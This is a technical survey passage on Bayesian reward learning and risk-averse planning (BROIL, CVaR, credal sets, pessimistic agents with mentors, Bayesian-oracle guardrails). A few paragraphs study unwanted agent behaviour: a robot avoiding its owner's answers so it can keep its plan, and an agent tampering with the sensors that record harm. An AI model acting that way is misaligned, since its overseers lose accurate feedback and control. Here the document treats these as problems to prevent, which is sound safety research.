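Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the standard way to compute a reward posterior. They treat a single prior as known and update it by Bayes' theorem, using the Boltzmann model of the demonstrator. They also show that Ng and Russell's older algorithm, which has no explicit prior, returns the most probable reward function under a Laplace prior when the optimal policy is fully specified.

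The posterior has no simple formula for its mean, so Ramachandran and Amir sample from it with PolicyWalk, a Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithm that visits reward functions roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. At each step, PolicyWalk proposes a slightly different reward function. It always moves to the new function if that one is more probable, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the new function's posterior probability divided by the current one's.

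The Boltzmann model takes the most computation because it needs the value of acting optimally under each proposed reward function, which means solving a planning problem. PolicyWalk reduces this work by storing the best policy for the current reward function. If that policy is still optimal after the proposed change, PolicyWalk doesn't need to find a new one. If it isn't, a few rounds of improvement usually make it optimal again. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, for a uniform prior over a sufficiently narrow range of rewards, the number of steps grows roughly with the square of the number of states. Ten times as many states therefore require about a hundred times as many steps, and each step also takes longer.

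Their planner needs only the mean of the posterior. For a fixed policy, the expected return is linear in the reward, so the policy's average return over the posterior equals its return under the average reward function. Finding the policy with the highest average return is therefore one ordinary planning problem. But such a planner assigns the same value to the shortcut above and to one that is certain to earn 0.5.

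### Bounding the loss

Brown and Niekum used the rest of the posterior to estimate how badly a policy might do. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they define a policy's loss under a reward function as the best possible return minus the policy's own return. They calculate this loss for every sampled reward function, sort the losses from smallest to largest, and find the value at risk, the loss that only the worst fraction τ of samples exceed. To allow for sampling error, they choose a slightly higher loss from the list. With 2,000 samples and τ = 0.05, they would take the 1,916th smallest loss instead of the 1,900th to have 95% confidence in the bound.

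They tested the bound on 200 random 9 × 9 grids. At τ = 0.05, it was at least as high as the true loss in 98% of cases. An older guarantee from Syed and Schapire would need 23,146 demonstrations to be as tight as the new bound was with one.

A driving simulator showed how the bound could help someone choose between existing policies. The learner saw one demonstration of 100 steps, in which the driver changed lanes at random but never hit anything or left the road. Brown and Niekum then bounded the losses of three policies, using both value at risk and a worst-case bound that ignores how probable each reward is:

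| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound on loss | Value-at-risk bound on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranks the only safe driver last. It assumes a reward function that penalises the largest difference from the demonstration, and the safe driver differs most in lane use because it keeps to the right lane. The value-at-risk bound ranks the drivers correctly because a demonstrator who cared mainly about lanes would probably not have avoided every collision.

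Finding the policy with the best value at risk is much harder than evaluating a given policy. Brown and Niekum tried changing the policy in one state at a time, always making the change that helped most, until no single change helped. This search can stop at a policy that isn't the best. Suppose one policy returns −10 under the first of 20 reward functions and 5 under the rest, and another returns −10 under the second and 5 under the rest. At τ = 0.1, value at risk is the second-lowest return, so both policies score 5. A policy that chooses between them with a coin toss returns −2.5 under both the first and second reward functions, so it scores −2.5. Each original policy scores well because it does badly under only one reward function, and any mixture of the two scores worse.

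An optimiser therefore has to choose which reward functions to ignore. With 2,000 samples and τ = 0.05 it can ignore 99, and there are too many combinations to check. Brown and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, citing a proof by Erick Delage and Shie Mannor. CVaR avoids this difficulty. In the same example, both policies and the coin toss have a CVaR of −2.5, and in general a mixture of two policies never has a lower CVaR than the average of their CVaRs. Any policy that small changes can't improve is therefore the best one overall.

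### Mixing the mean and the tail

Brown and colleagues called their method Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning, or BROIL. It looks for the policy that maximises

λ × mean return + (1 − λ) × CVaR of the return,

where both terms are taken over the reward posterior and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 this is Ramachandran and Amir's planner, and at λ = 0 only the tail matters. The user chooses λ to suit the task. Brown and colleagues contrast a car that sees an unfamiliar object on the road with a vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern, where a mistake is much cheaper.

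In the shortcut example with τ = 0.1, the tail consists of the two bad reward functions, so the shortcut's CVaR is −4. BROIL takes the shortcut if 0.5λ − 4(1 − λ) > 0, so λ must exceed 8/9. At τ = 0.2, the tail also includes two reward functions under which the shortcut earns +1. The CVaR rises to −1.5, and the threshold for λ falls to 0.75. A planner with λ = 0 would take the shortcut only if τ were above 0.5.

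To optimise this objective, BROIL uses another way of writing CVaR, due to Rockafellar and Uryasev. If p_i is the posterior probability of reward function i, then

CVaR = max over σ of [σ − (1/τ) × Σ p_i × max(0, σ − return_i)].

Here σ is the threshold that maximizes the formula, and the sum measures how far returns fall below it. For the shortcut at τ = 0.2, the best σ is 1. Returns fall 5 below this threshold under the two bad reward functions, which have a combined probability of 0.1, so the formula gives 1 − (0.1 × 5) / 0.2 = −1.5, as before.

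The rest resembles the linear program of Syed and colleagues. The unknowns are again the visit counts x(s, a), together with σ and one shortfall z_i for each sampled reward function. The program maximises

λ × Σ p_i return_i + (1 − λ) × [σ − (1/τ) × Σ p_i z_i]

subject to z_i ≥ σ − return_i, z_i ≥ 0 and the same constraints on x as in the older program. Every return is linear in x, so a standard solver finds the optimum in polynomial time. The resulting policy may be random.

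BROIL has a robust version, which uses the return as above, and a baseline-regret version, which first subtracts the demonstrator's return under the same reward function. In the baseline-regret version, only departures from the demonstrator's behaviour can be risky. For example, if the robot crosses red ground exactly as often as the demonstrator did, its uncertainty about the reward for red ground cancels out.

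### Old machines and red cells

The first experiment used no demonstrations. A factory machine passes through four states as it ages, and in each state the operator either replaces parts or does nothing. Doing nothing has a low average cost, but its cost distribution has a longer tail as the machine gets older. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from a prior over these costs and set τ = 0.01.

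With λ = 1, the policy never replaced parts, while with λ = 0 it always replaced them in the oldest state and sometimes in the second and third. Randomising helps because waiting and replacing parts are rarely both extremely costly under the same reward function, so a mixture limits the damage from either. With intermediate values of λ, BROIL greatly improved the tail for a small loss in the mean. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because at τ = 0.01 the CVaR averages only 20 of the 2,000 samples.

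In the second experiment, the robot had to reach the corner of a small grid of white and red cells without knowing the penalty for either colour. It saw one demonstration that suggested a preference for white, but the demonstrator never visited the cells at the top right. From there, the shortest way to the goal led through red. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from the posterior, with β = 10, and set τ = 0.05.

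With λ = 0, the baseline-regret version avoided red cells completely, and it crossed them more readily as λ rose. The robust version took a shortcut through one red cell even at λ = 0. Some of the sampled reward functions give white cells a large penalty and red cells only a slightly larger one, so under those functions a long path over white cells is the bad outcome. The two versions used the same posterior, τ and λ, but differed on whether to enter red cells because they defined loss differently.

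Brown and colleagues compared these policies with two others. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a common method that fits a single reward function, produced a highly random policy that sometimes crossed red cells and sometimes moved away from the goal. The linear program of Syed and colleagues produced a policy that avoided red cells but took unnecessary steps, because the program was designed to match how often the demonstrator had visited each colour. In the baseline-regret comparison, BROIL outperformed both methods on the mean and on the tail.

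This comparison favours BROIL in two ways. Brown and colleagues scored all the policies on the posterior that BROIL had optimised for, and had no true reward function to check against. They also removed the older program's assumption that the designer knows which features are good, because BROIL was not given that information. Without that assumption, the older program was reduced to imitation.

BROIL took 119 seconds on a laptop to plan on a 60 × 60 grid, which has 3,600 states. Brown and colleagues cite two hours on a similar grid for a method that applies CVaR to chance outcomes under a known reward. But the 119 seconds don't include sampling the posterior, which still required solving planning problems repeatedly.

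### From linear programs to policy gradients

A linear program needs a list of states and their transition probabilities, which isn't available for a robot arm moving through continuous space. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) therefore adapted BROIL to policy-gradient training, which runs a policy and adjusts its parameters to make the actions that worked well more likely.

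Their version, PG-BROIL, scores every batch of runs under all the sampled reward functions. It finds σ by trying each of the resulting average returns, then adjusts the policy with reward function i weighted by

p_i × (λ + (1 − λ)/τ) if its return is at or below σ, and p_i × λ otherwise.

With 20 equally probable reward functions, λ = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, the two in the tail each get a weight of 0.275 and the other 18 each get 0.025. The extra scoring takes computation but no extra robot runs, which are often the bottleneck.

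Javed and colleagues first tried PG-BROIL on three tasks with a known prior over rewards. In the first, a cart balanced a pole on a track where the value of each position was uncertain. In the second, a simulated robot had to reach a goal past grey ground that was slightly good on average but had a 5% chance of being disastrous. With a high λ the robot drove straight through the grey ground, and with a low λ it went almost entirely around it. In the third, a robot arm entered an area of uncertain reward less often as λ fell. On the grey-ground task, though, the policy trained with λ = 0, which optimizes only for the tail, had both a lower mean and a lower CVaR than the one trained with λ = 0.2. Training on the tail alone can be unstable, probably because a small change in the policy can abruptly change which reward functions fall in the tail.

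In all three tasks, τ was no larger than the probability of the worst reward function. On the grey ground, for instance, τ was 0.04 and the disaster had probability 0.05. The CVaR therefore equalled the worst case, and PG-BROIL mixed the mean with maximin. Javed and colleagues report that λ had little or no effect on behaviour once τ reached 0.2.

The next two tasks used a posterior learned from a few comparisons between demonstrations. In TrashBot, a robot had to collect rubbish and keep out of a grey border, and the posterior was learned from only three comparisons. In the other, a robot arm had to reach a target, sometimes past an area that no demonstration had entered. The table gives averages per episode.

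| Method | Rubbish collected | Steps in grey border | Arm's steps at target | Arm's steps in doubtful area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrator's actions | 3.4 | 2.7 | 39.9 | 11.3 |
| GAIL (adversarial imitation) | 2.2 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| RAIL (GAIL made cautious about chance) | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| Most likely reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 16.8 | 28.4 |
| Mean reward of the posterior | 1.6 | 1.2 | 94.5 | 13.5 |
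| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 102.0 | 1.7 |

The last two rows are the most informative, because both methods inferred the posterior in the same way and differed only in how they planned. In TrashBot, planning cautiously made the robot collect more rubbish. The mean reward function valued being on white ground about as much as picking up rubbish, so a robot could score well by wandering around. Some of the sampled reward functions gave white ground a negative value. PG-BROIL had to do well under those too, which meant collecting rubbish. With the arm, the mean reward for the unexplored area happened to be positive, so the mean planner often moved the arm into it.

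On a third task, the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9 and none of the other methods scored above 1.7. But for TrashBot and Boxing, Javed and colleagues report results for the best λ they tried, and someone deploying a robot would have to choose λ without seeing the results. In TrashBot they kept 20 sampled reward functions and set τ = 0.05, so the tail was a single sample and the objective was again a mixture of the mean and the worst case.

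### A credal set around one posterior

CVaR is always a worst case of some kind. It equals the lowest average return over all the ways of reweighting the reward functions that give none of them more than 1/τ times its posterior probability:

CVaR = min over q of Σ q_i × return_i, where 0 ≤ q_i ≤ p_i/τ and Σ q_i = 1.

An adversary minimizes the average by putting as much weight as the limit allows on the worst reward function, then on the next worst, until the weights add up to 1. The weight then falls on exactly the worst share τ of the posterior. In the shortcut example at τ = 0.1, each reward function has probability 0.05 and can receive at most 0.5 of the weight. The adversary puts all the weight on the two bad ones, and the average is −4. At τ = 0.2 the limit is 0.25, so half the weight has to go to reward functions under which the shortcut earns +1, and the average is −1.5. *Adversarial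 Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same identity to chance outcomes to train policies that tolerate errors in the environment model.

The permitted weightings form a credal set, so BROIL at λ = 0 is maximin over that set. A higher λ shrinks the set towards the posterior. In effect, BROIL multiplies the probability of the bad reward functions by up to λ + (1 − λ)/τ. The shortcut stops being worthwhile when their combined probability reaches 0.2, twice its value under the posterior. The two thresholds therefore come from setting the multiplier to 2, which happens at λ = 8/9 with τ = 0.1 and at λ = 0.75 with τ = 0.2.

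The learner conditions a single prior on the evidence and builds the set afterwards, so it doesn't need an update rule for credal sets. This lets it learn where a learner that starts with every possible prior could not. In the rug example, with β = 1 and an even prior, the probability that the rug is delicate falls to 0.14 after the owner drives across once and to 0.026 after a second crossing. At τ = 0.1 the set contains probabilities up to ten times as high. After one crossing the set still includes a probability of 1, so the robot goes around. After two, its upper limit is 0.26, so driving across is worth at least 1.22, against 1 for going around, and the robot drives across. Drawing more samples from the posterior makes these figures more accurate, but it makes the planner that follows its single worst sample increasingly cautious.

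Like the posterior it is built from, the set can't reflect how much evidence there was. If a programmer had written 0.026 into the prior and there had been no crossings, the robot would have the same set at τ = 0.1, from 0 to 0.26, and would drive across. A learner with a set of priors would treat the two situations differently. If its priors ran from 0.1 to 0.9, full Bayesian updating would leave that whole range unchanged before the first crossing and narrow it to between 0.003 and 0.19 after the second crossing.

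A set built in this way also cannot recover a reward function that the prior left out. If a reward function has posterior probability zero, its limit is zero divided by τ, which is still zero. Brown and colleagues suggest that users without a good prior use techniques from robust Bayesian analysis, a branch of statistics that studies how conclusions vary over a class of priors.

### Trusting the demonstrator too much

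A wrong demonstrator model can do the same damage without ruling anything out completely. Suppose the owner of the rug behaves as β = 1 implies, but the robot assumes β = 5. After one crossing, the robot puts the probability of "delicate" at about 0.00005, when it should be 0.14. That is too low by a factor of roughly 3,000, and CVaR at τ = 0.1 can raise it by a factor of 10 at most. If the robot had kept both values of β and updated under each, its upper probability of "delicate" would still be 0.14, and a maximin planner would plan for that probability. But if the range of β were wide enough to include people who act almost at random, the planner would go around the rug.

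Brown and Niekum saw the effect in their grid tests. When the demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time, β values above 1 and up to 10 gave bounds that were usually right and tighter than the worst case. At β = 50, the bound was often below the true loss. Earlier researchers had used values from 25 to 500 for expert demonstrators.

Bajgar and colleagues later trained their learner on demonstrators with four different values of the rationality parameter β, using four assumed values of β for each. Slightly underestimating the demonstrator's rationality did less harm than overestimating it, and with very few demonstrations, a deliberate underestimate worked best. An underestimate slows learning and, like down-weighting the likelihood with a low α, keeps reward functions under consideration that a stricter reading of the evidence would rule out.

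Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that demonstrations alone can't in general determine both what people want and how they fall short of it, so the behaviour model can't always be estimated from the same demonstrations. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites this result and a later one by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, that a wrong behaviour model almost always leads to a wrong reward function. It proposes learning the link between behaviour and reward from examples where both are available. This removes the need to assume a model of how people behave, but it requires assuming that the next person resembles those in the examples.

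*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) deals with a narrower error. People often attend to some features of a task and neglect others, and an ordinary learner would infer that they don't care about the neglected ones. The robot therefore asks for extra demonstrations that focus on the features it is unsure about. In the new demonstrations, it gives those features a high β and the rest a low β, and it assumes that both sets of demonstrations reflect the same reward function. A person who ignored the rug while demonstrating how to vacuum can then show the robot whether the rug matters to them.

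### Cheaper posteriors

The other obstacle was the cost of sampling. Going from a reward function to optimal Q-values requires planning, but going the other way takes one step:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected value of the best Q-value in the next state).

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) samples Q-values and computes the rewards from them. Its algorithm, ValueWalk, handled larger problems than PolicyWalk and was the first Markov chain Monte Carlo method of this kind for continuous spaces.

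Bajgar and colleagues use the same shortcut but drop the sampling. They train a neural network to output the mean, spread and correlations of the Q-values, and treat the whole posterior as Gaussian. Most training runs took 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core. Their method was the first in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to work from raw pixels. With 20 demonstrations of the Atari game Pong and about 90 minutes on a graphics card, it scored 19.7, against 20.0 for a leading imitation method that has no posterior.

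The Gaussian approximation is good on average but weaker in the tail. On the 64-cell grids, its 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time, compared with 52% for an earlier fast method. Switching from the mean to CVaR at τ = 0.1 lowered the score under the true reward from 70.8 to 66.9 with the fast Gaussian posterior, but left it almost unchanged with ValueWalk's more accurate samples (75.4 and 75.8).

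Researchers who train language models face the same problem on a larger scale. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) studies rewards for partial chains of reasoning, where the reward is the probability that a continuation reaches a correct answer. Computing an exact posterior over such reward models is infeasible, so the method trains several of them, treats each as one hypothesis and takes a weighted average.

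A learner can also use its posterior to choose which demonstrations to request. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the value-at-risk bound to pick those that should most reduce the possible loss of the robot's current policy. Bajgar and colleagues combined this rule with their faster method for computing the posterior in a simulated moon landing, where the learner chose the situations in which the expert would act. It learned substantially faster than with randomly chosen situations.

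## 2020 to 2026: cautious agents that keep learning while they act

BROIL plans once, from a fixed posterior. When an agent learns between actions, each observation changes its set of distributions and may change which action has the best worst case. The agent may then prefer a different action from the one it planned, even if the plan accounted for that observation.

### One observation, two broken plans

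A household robot has three hypotheses, R, B and Y, about what its owner wants. It gives R a probability of 1/3. B and Y share the other 2/3 in unknown proportion, like the blue and yellow marbles in Ellsberg's urn. The robot will learn whether Y is true and then choose between two actions. Action r gives a reward of 1 if R is true and 0 if B is true, and action b gives a reward of 1 if B is true and 0 if R is true.

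The maximin plan depends on what the actions pay under Y. If both pay 1, action b pays under everything except R, so its expected value is exactly 2/3. Action r pays under everything except B, whose probability could be as high as 2/3, so its lower expectation is 1/3 and the maximin plan is b. If both pay 0 under Y, the expected value of r is exactly 1/3 and that of b could be 0, so the maximin plan is r.

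Now the robot learns that Y is false. Under full Bayesian updating, the probability of R ranges from 1/3, if B had the whole 2/3, to 1, if B had none of it. The lower expectation is then 1/3 for action r and 0 for action b, so the robot chooses r. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the distribution that made "not Y" most probable, which gives B the whole 2/3, so the robot chooses b.

| Both actions pay under Y | Maximin plan | Choice after "not Y", full Bayesian | Choice after "not Y", maximum likelihood |
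|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | r (switches) | b (keeps the plan) |
| 0 | r | r (keeps the plan) | b (switches) |

The best plan depends on the rewards the actions would have earned under Y. Both rules ignore those rewards once Y is false, which seems reasonable, but any rule that does this and picks a single action must break one of the two plans. Randomising doesn't help the full Bayesian robot, because after "not Y" it would toss a fair coin, which guarantees 1/2 but departs from both plans.

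A robot that foresees its own switch may prefer to avoid the observation. If both actions give a reward of 1 under Y, the full Bayesian robot would choose b without the observation, which guarantees 2/3. With the observation it will choose r, which guarantees only 1/3 when judged beforehand. It would therefore give up as much as 1/3 in guaranteed value to avoid the observation, or 1/6 if it can toss the coin. The maximum-likelihood robot would give up the same 1/3 when both actions give a reward of 0 under Y. By contrast, an agent that maximises expected value under a single distribution never lowers its expected value by looking at free evidence. This flaw is awkward in a reward learner because the evidence it wants to avoid could be its owner's answer to a question.

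Pires's consistency requirement, which full Bayesian updating meets, does not prevent any of this, because it covers only contracts that pay, if the event does not occur, exactly what the action is worth given that it does. Hanany and Klibanoff's method keeps both plans, but it makes the robot's beliefs after "not Y" depend on payoffs under a hypothesis the robot knows to be false. The robot could also fix a complete policy in advance and stick to it, but it would then have to plan for every possible observation before seeing any.

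### The worst tenth of what is left

CVaR has a similar problem, even though the agent updates a single prior by Bayes' theorem. For example, a delivery robot with τ = 0.1 has a clear road on 90% of days and earns 10. On the other 10%, the road is blocked, and the robot can either wait and earn 0 or cross unfamiliar ground. Under its reward posterior, crossing is worth 4 with probability 0.9 and −6 with probability 0.1.

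Before the robot sets out, the worst tenth of outcomes are the days when the road is blocked. Crossing earns 3 on average on those days and waiting earns 0, so the robot plans to cross. When it finds the road blocked and recomputes CVaR, crossing earns −6 in the worst tenth of the remaining outcomes, so it waits. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions in Markov Decision Processes*, list this time inconsistency among the reasons CVaR is hard to optimise over a sequence of decisions.

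The robot can avoid the reversal by tracking how much the adversary in the worst-case form of CVaR has already changed the probabilities. With τ = 0.1, the adversary can multiply probabilities by up to 10. Raising the probability of the blockage from 0.1 to 1 uses the whole factor of 10. The adversary then can't make the −6 any more likely, so once the road is blocked the right level is τ = 1, the ordinary mean, and the robot crosses as planned.

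Rigter and colleagues use this account in a game between an adversary and an agent that is still learning how its environment behaves. After the agent chooses an action, the adversary multiplies the probability of each possible next state by a factor ξ that it chooses for that state, up to 1/y, where y is the current level and starts at τ. The level in that next state becomes y × ξ. Each state also includes the history so far, which determines the agent's posterior. Within this limit, the adversary can therefore make bad environments more probable, bad luck within an environment more probable, or both.

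The game is too large to solve exactly, so their algorithm searches a tree of possible futures and uses a statistical model to guess which of the adversary's moves are worth trying. They tested it on two tasks. In one, the agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet on six rounds of a game that probably favours it. In the other, a car must reach a destination over four types of road with unknown travel times. The table gives average returns over 2,000 episodes.

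| Planner | Betting, worst 3% | Betting, worst 20% | Betting, all | Driving, worst 3% | Driving, worst 20% | Driving, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the mean | 0.0 | 17.1 | 59.4 | 5.6 | 21.5 | 50.2 |
| CVaR, τ = 0.2 | 0.0 | 20.1 | 46.8 | 18.9 | 27.8 | 38.3 |
| CVaR, τ = 0.03 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 23.5 | 25.4 | 29.6 |

At τ = 0.03 the agent hardly bets. A planner that fixed the chance of winning at its average, 10/11, and guarded only against bad luck kept betting, and it averaged 0 in its worst 3% of episodes. With that fixed chance, the probability of losing the first three bets is 0.08%. Under the actual prior it is 3.5%, because an early loss suggests that the game is unfavourable and makes further losses more likely.

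The tree search was much faster than value iteration, the most thorough alternative. It took 18 seconds per betting episode at τ = 0.03, while value iteration took more than two hours to solve the game. In the driving task, a policy-gradient method did slightly better than the tree search at τ = 0.03 and worse at τ = 0.2, after about ten hours of training in each case. All the test environments came from the planner's own prior, so the experiments didn't test how well the tree search works when that prior is wrong.

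*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) shows that the account itself is also flawed. It gives the right CVaR for a fixed policy but can fail when the agent uses it to choose a policy. The agent should commit to a policy before the adversary uses its budget. In the step-by-step calculation, however, the agent's action can depend on the current level, which shows how much of the budget the adversary has already used. The calculation can therefore give a higher CVaR than any policy achieves, and choose the wrong policy, however finely it divides the levels. Hau and colleagues list the algorithm of Rigter and colleagues among those whose claimed optimality this result refutes. The returns in the table remain valid because they come from episodes that the agents played.

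Godbout and Durand add an example in which no single policy of this kind is best for every starting level of caution, and they advise training a separate policy for each level needed. Methods that track the reward collected so far, instead of the adversary's budget, avoid the flaw, but they have to plan over a continuous quantity with no fixed bounds, which researchers have generally considered impractical.

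### Pessimism and a mentor

An agent can also keep a posterior over whole models of the world and plan for the worst of the more probable ones. The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) ranks its models by posterior probability and keeps the top ones until their total probability exceeds a threshold c, such as 95%. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. After each observation, the agent updates the posterior by Bayes' theorem and selects the models again, so a dropped model can return if later evidence favours it.

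Such an agent avoids novelty and would learn little by itself, so it has a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor from its posteriors, and calculates how much reward that mentor would get in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, the mentor acts instead. The mentor also acts whenever the agent's best worst-case value is zero.

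Cohen and Hutter prove that, if the agent's models include the true world and the true mentor, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and its probability of asking for help falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 1/2, the agent eventually takes the better action more than half the time.

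Their safety result concerns events that have never happened, such as a fire in the building. If the agent's class of models is rich enough, it contains a twin of the true model that agrees with it until the first fire and then predicts zero reward for ever. No evidence from before the first fire can separate the two, so the twin's posterior probability stays at a fixed fraction f of the true model's. As long as the agent keeps the twin, any policy that starts a fire now has a worst-case value of zero. The agent will then do something else or leave the choice to the mentor. If w is the prior probability of the true model, the probability that the agent ever causes the first fire is at most

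(1 − c) / (f × w).

The designers don't need to describe the fire or even think of it. But the required pessimism can be extreme. If f and w are both 0.01, keeping 95% of the posterior guarantees nothing, and bringing the bound down to 5% requires keeping 99.9995%. A long period in which the mentor makes all the decisions would help by raising the probability of the true model before the agent takes over. Harmless new actions have twins too, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent leaves many of them to its mentor.

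The agent recomputes its worst case at every step, so it can abandon its plans much as the household robot did. Cohen and Hutter prove their guarantees for an agent that recomputes, so the guarantees still hold. However, the performance guarantee doesn't limit how long the agent may take to meet it. Cohen and Hutter ran no experiments because computing the posterior is intractable for a class of models this general.

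### A bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar set for a guardrail, a check that blocks a proposed action if it is too likely to cause harm. The guardrail ranks the models from most to least probable and keeps each model whose posterior probability is at least a fraction κ of the combined probability of that model and all the models above it. Its estimate of harm is the highest probability of harm under any model it keeps.

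For example, suppose four models have posterior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02, and the probability that an action causes harm is 1%, 2%, 50% and 90% under them, respectively. At κ = 0.1, the third model's posterior of 0.08 is below the required 0.098, so the guardrail keeps only the first two models and estimates the risk at 2%. Although the guardrail is meant to be cautious, this is lower than the plain Bayesian estimate of 7%, which averages over the whole posterior. At κ = 0.05, the guardrail also keeps the third model, and its estimate rises to 50%.

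The guarantee requires a much smaller κ. If κ is below δ times the prior probability of the true model, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true model stays in the set at every step, so the estimate is never below the true risk. This holds even when the agent's own actions affect which data it sees. If the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the guardrail can use the single model with the highest product of posterior probability and probability of harm. After enough data, its estimate is never below the true risk, but the theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed.

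Bengio and colleagues tested both guardrails on a ten-armed slot machine that explodes if a single reward is too high, so the agent's goal conflicts directly with safety. The reward depends on ten hidden yes-or-no values, which gives 1,024 equally probable models. A guarantee with 95% confidence therefore needs a κ below 0.00005. Over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps, the guardrail rarely blocked anything when κ was near 1, and the machine often exploded. When κ was near 0, it blocked almost every action, which left few explosions and little reward. At intermediate values of κ, the guardrail did about as well as the plain posterior average, sometimes with less reward and more explosions.

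The estimates were too high more often than the theory required, but with a large κ, the overestimates came mainly from safer actions, where they matter less. For actions with a true risk of 50%, a guardrail with a large κ usually underestimated the risk. Risk also accumulates over many actions, even with a strict limit on each. An agent that took 25 actions with a 10% risk each would cause an explosion with probability 0.93.

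The set can also help stop an agent from tampering with the sensors that record harm. One model may predict when harm happens and another when the sensors record it. As long as the sensors work, the data can't distinguish these models, and with a small enough κ the guardrail probably keeps both in the set. If the first model counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. This is only a theoretical possibility for now. Finding the set while the agent runs is much harder than approximating the posterior, and nobody has bounded how many harmless actions the guardrail would block.

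### Hypotheses that are themselves sets

The pessimistic agent and the guardrail both assume that one of their models gives the right probabilities. This is a strong assumption for a household robot. Fixed probabilities may describe how a cup falls, but people change their behaviour, partly in response to the robot. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, therefore let each hypothesis assign a credal set to every action. In each round the environment may use any distribution in the true hypothesis's set, even one chosen to hurt the learner. The learner can find out which sets are possible, but it may never be able to predict which distribution the environment will use next, just as an observer may be unable to predict how the administrators will refill Epstein and Schneider's urns.

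They measure success by regret, the reward that the learner misses compared with an agent that knew the true hypothesis and played maximin:

regret = T × V − expected total reward, where V = max over actions of min over P in the action's set of the expected reward,

and T is the number of rounds. Regret that grows more slowly than T means that the average reward approaches the guaranteed value V, or exceeds it if the environment is friendlier than it has to be.

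The updating works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis is a bettor, and the market's odds are the learner's forecast. A hypothesis bets according to the distribution in its set that is closest to the forecast, so it neither gains nor loses if its set contains the forecast. The algorithm chooses odds that keep the total wealth constant whatever the outcome. A true hypothesis that kept disagreeing with the forecast would on average get richer until it owned more than the total wealth. Since this is impossible, its total disagreement stays below ln(2N/δ) with probability 1 − δ, where N is the number of hypotheses. The learner drops any hypothesis whose total disagreement exceeds that limit, which resembles a likelihood cut but applies to whole sets of distributions.

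One additional bettor profits when the forecast is too optimistic, an error that a true hypothesis can't always correct. For example, if the hypothesis guarantees that an action yields at least 0.7 and the action actually yields 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis but too high.

Whether a class of hypotheses is learnable depends on how much the learner can lose to hypotheses it can't yet tell apart from its forecast. Appel and Kosoy prove that if this loss shrinks more slowly than every power of the remaining disagreement, no learner can keep its regret over T rounds or episodes within a constant multiple of T^α for any α below 1. If the loss shrinks at least as fast as some power, and good enough forecasts are available, their algorithm can do so for some α below 1. Its regret grows with √T for robust linear bandits, in which each hypothesis consists of linear constraints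 on the outcomes. For tasks with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, it grows with H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew with T^(2/3). For a million episodes, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000. The new algorithm needs fewer episodes, but Appel and Kosoy don't show that it can run in a reasonable time.

### Which classes are tractable

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a class of robust bandit problems for which a polynomial-time learner has regret of about √T, the best possible rate up to logarithms. In this class, the learner's options, called arms, are the points of a ball, and so are the possible outcomes. The reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that relate the arm to the average outcome. The solution set of these equations must also stay clear of merely grazing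 the edge of the outcome ball.

The learner keeps an ellipsoid that covers the combinations of arm and average outcome seen so far. It scores each arm by the minimum over all outcomes of

reward + λ × (penalty for lying far outside the ellipsoid).

The algorithm plays the arm with the highest score until the average outcome strays too far, then stretches the ellipsoid and starts a new block. It needs only about log T blocks. A block of n rounds adds at most about λ + n/λ to the regret, so setting λ to √T gives a total regret of about √T. Kosoy and Pathak's first version used blocks of fixed length, and its regret grew with T^(2/3). OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved this to √T.

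This learner is pessimistic about what the environment will do under a hypothesis but optimistic about which hypothesis is true, because it discounts bad outcomes it has never seen. Its optimism makes it explore, which is acceptable when a bad arm loses only a few rounds of reward. Cohen and Hutter point out that no regret bound is possible in general when a single mistake can be permanent, and their pessimistic agent is meant for that setting.

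Small changes to the class make fast learning impossible, under standard assumptions about computational complexity:

| Arms | Outcomes | Hypotheses | Fast learner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | Linear equations | Yes |
| Simplex | Ball | Linear equations | Yes |
| Ball | Simplex | Linear equations | No |
| Polytope, such as a cube | Ball | Linear equations | No |
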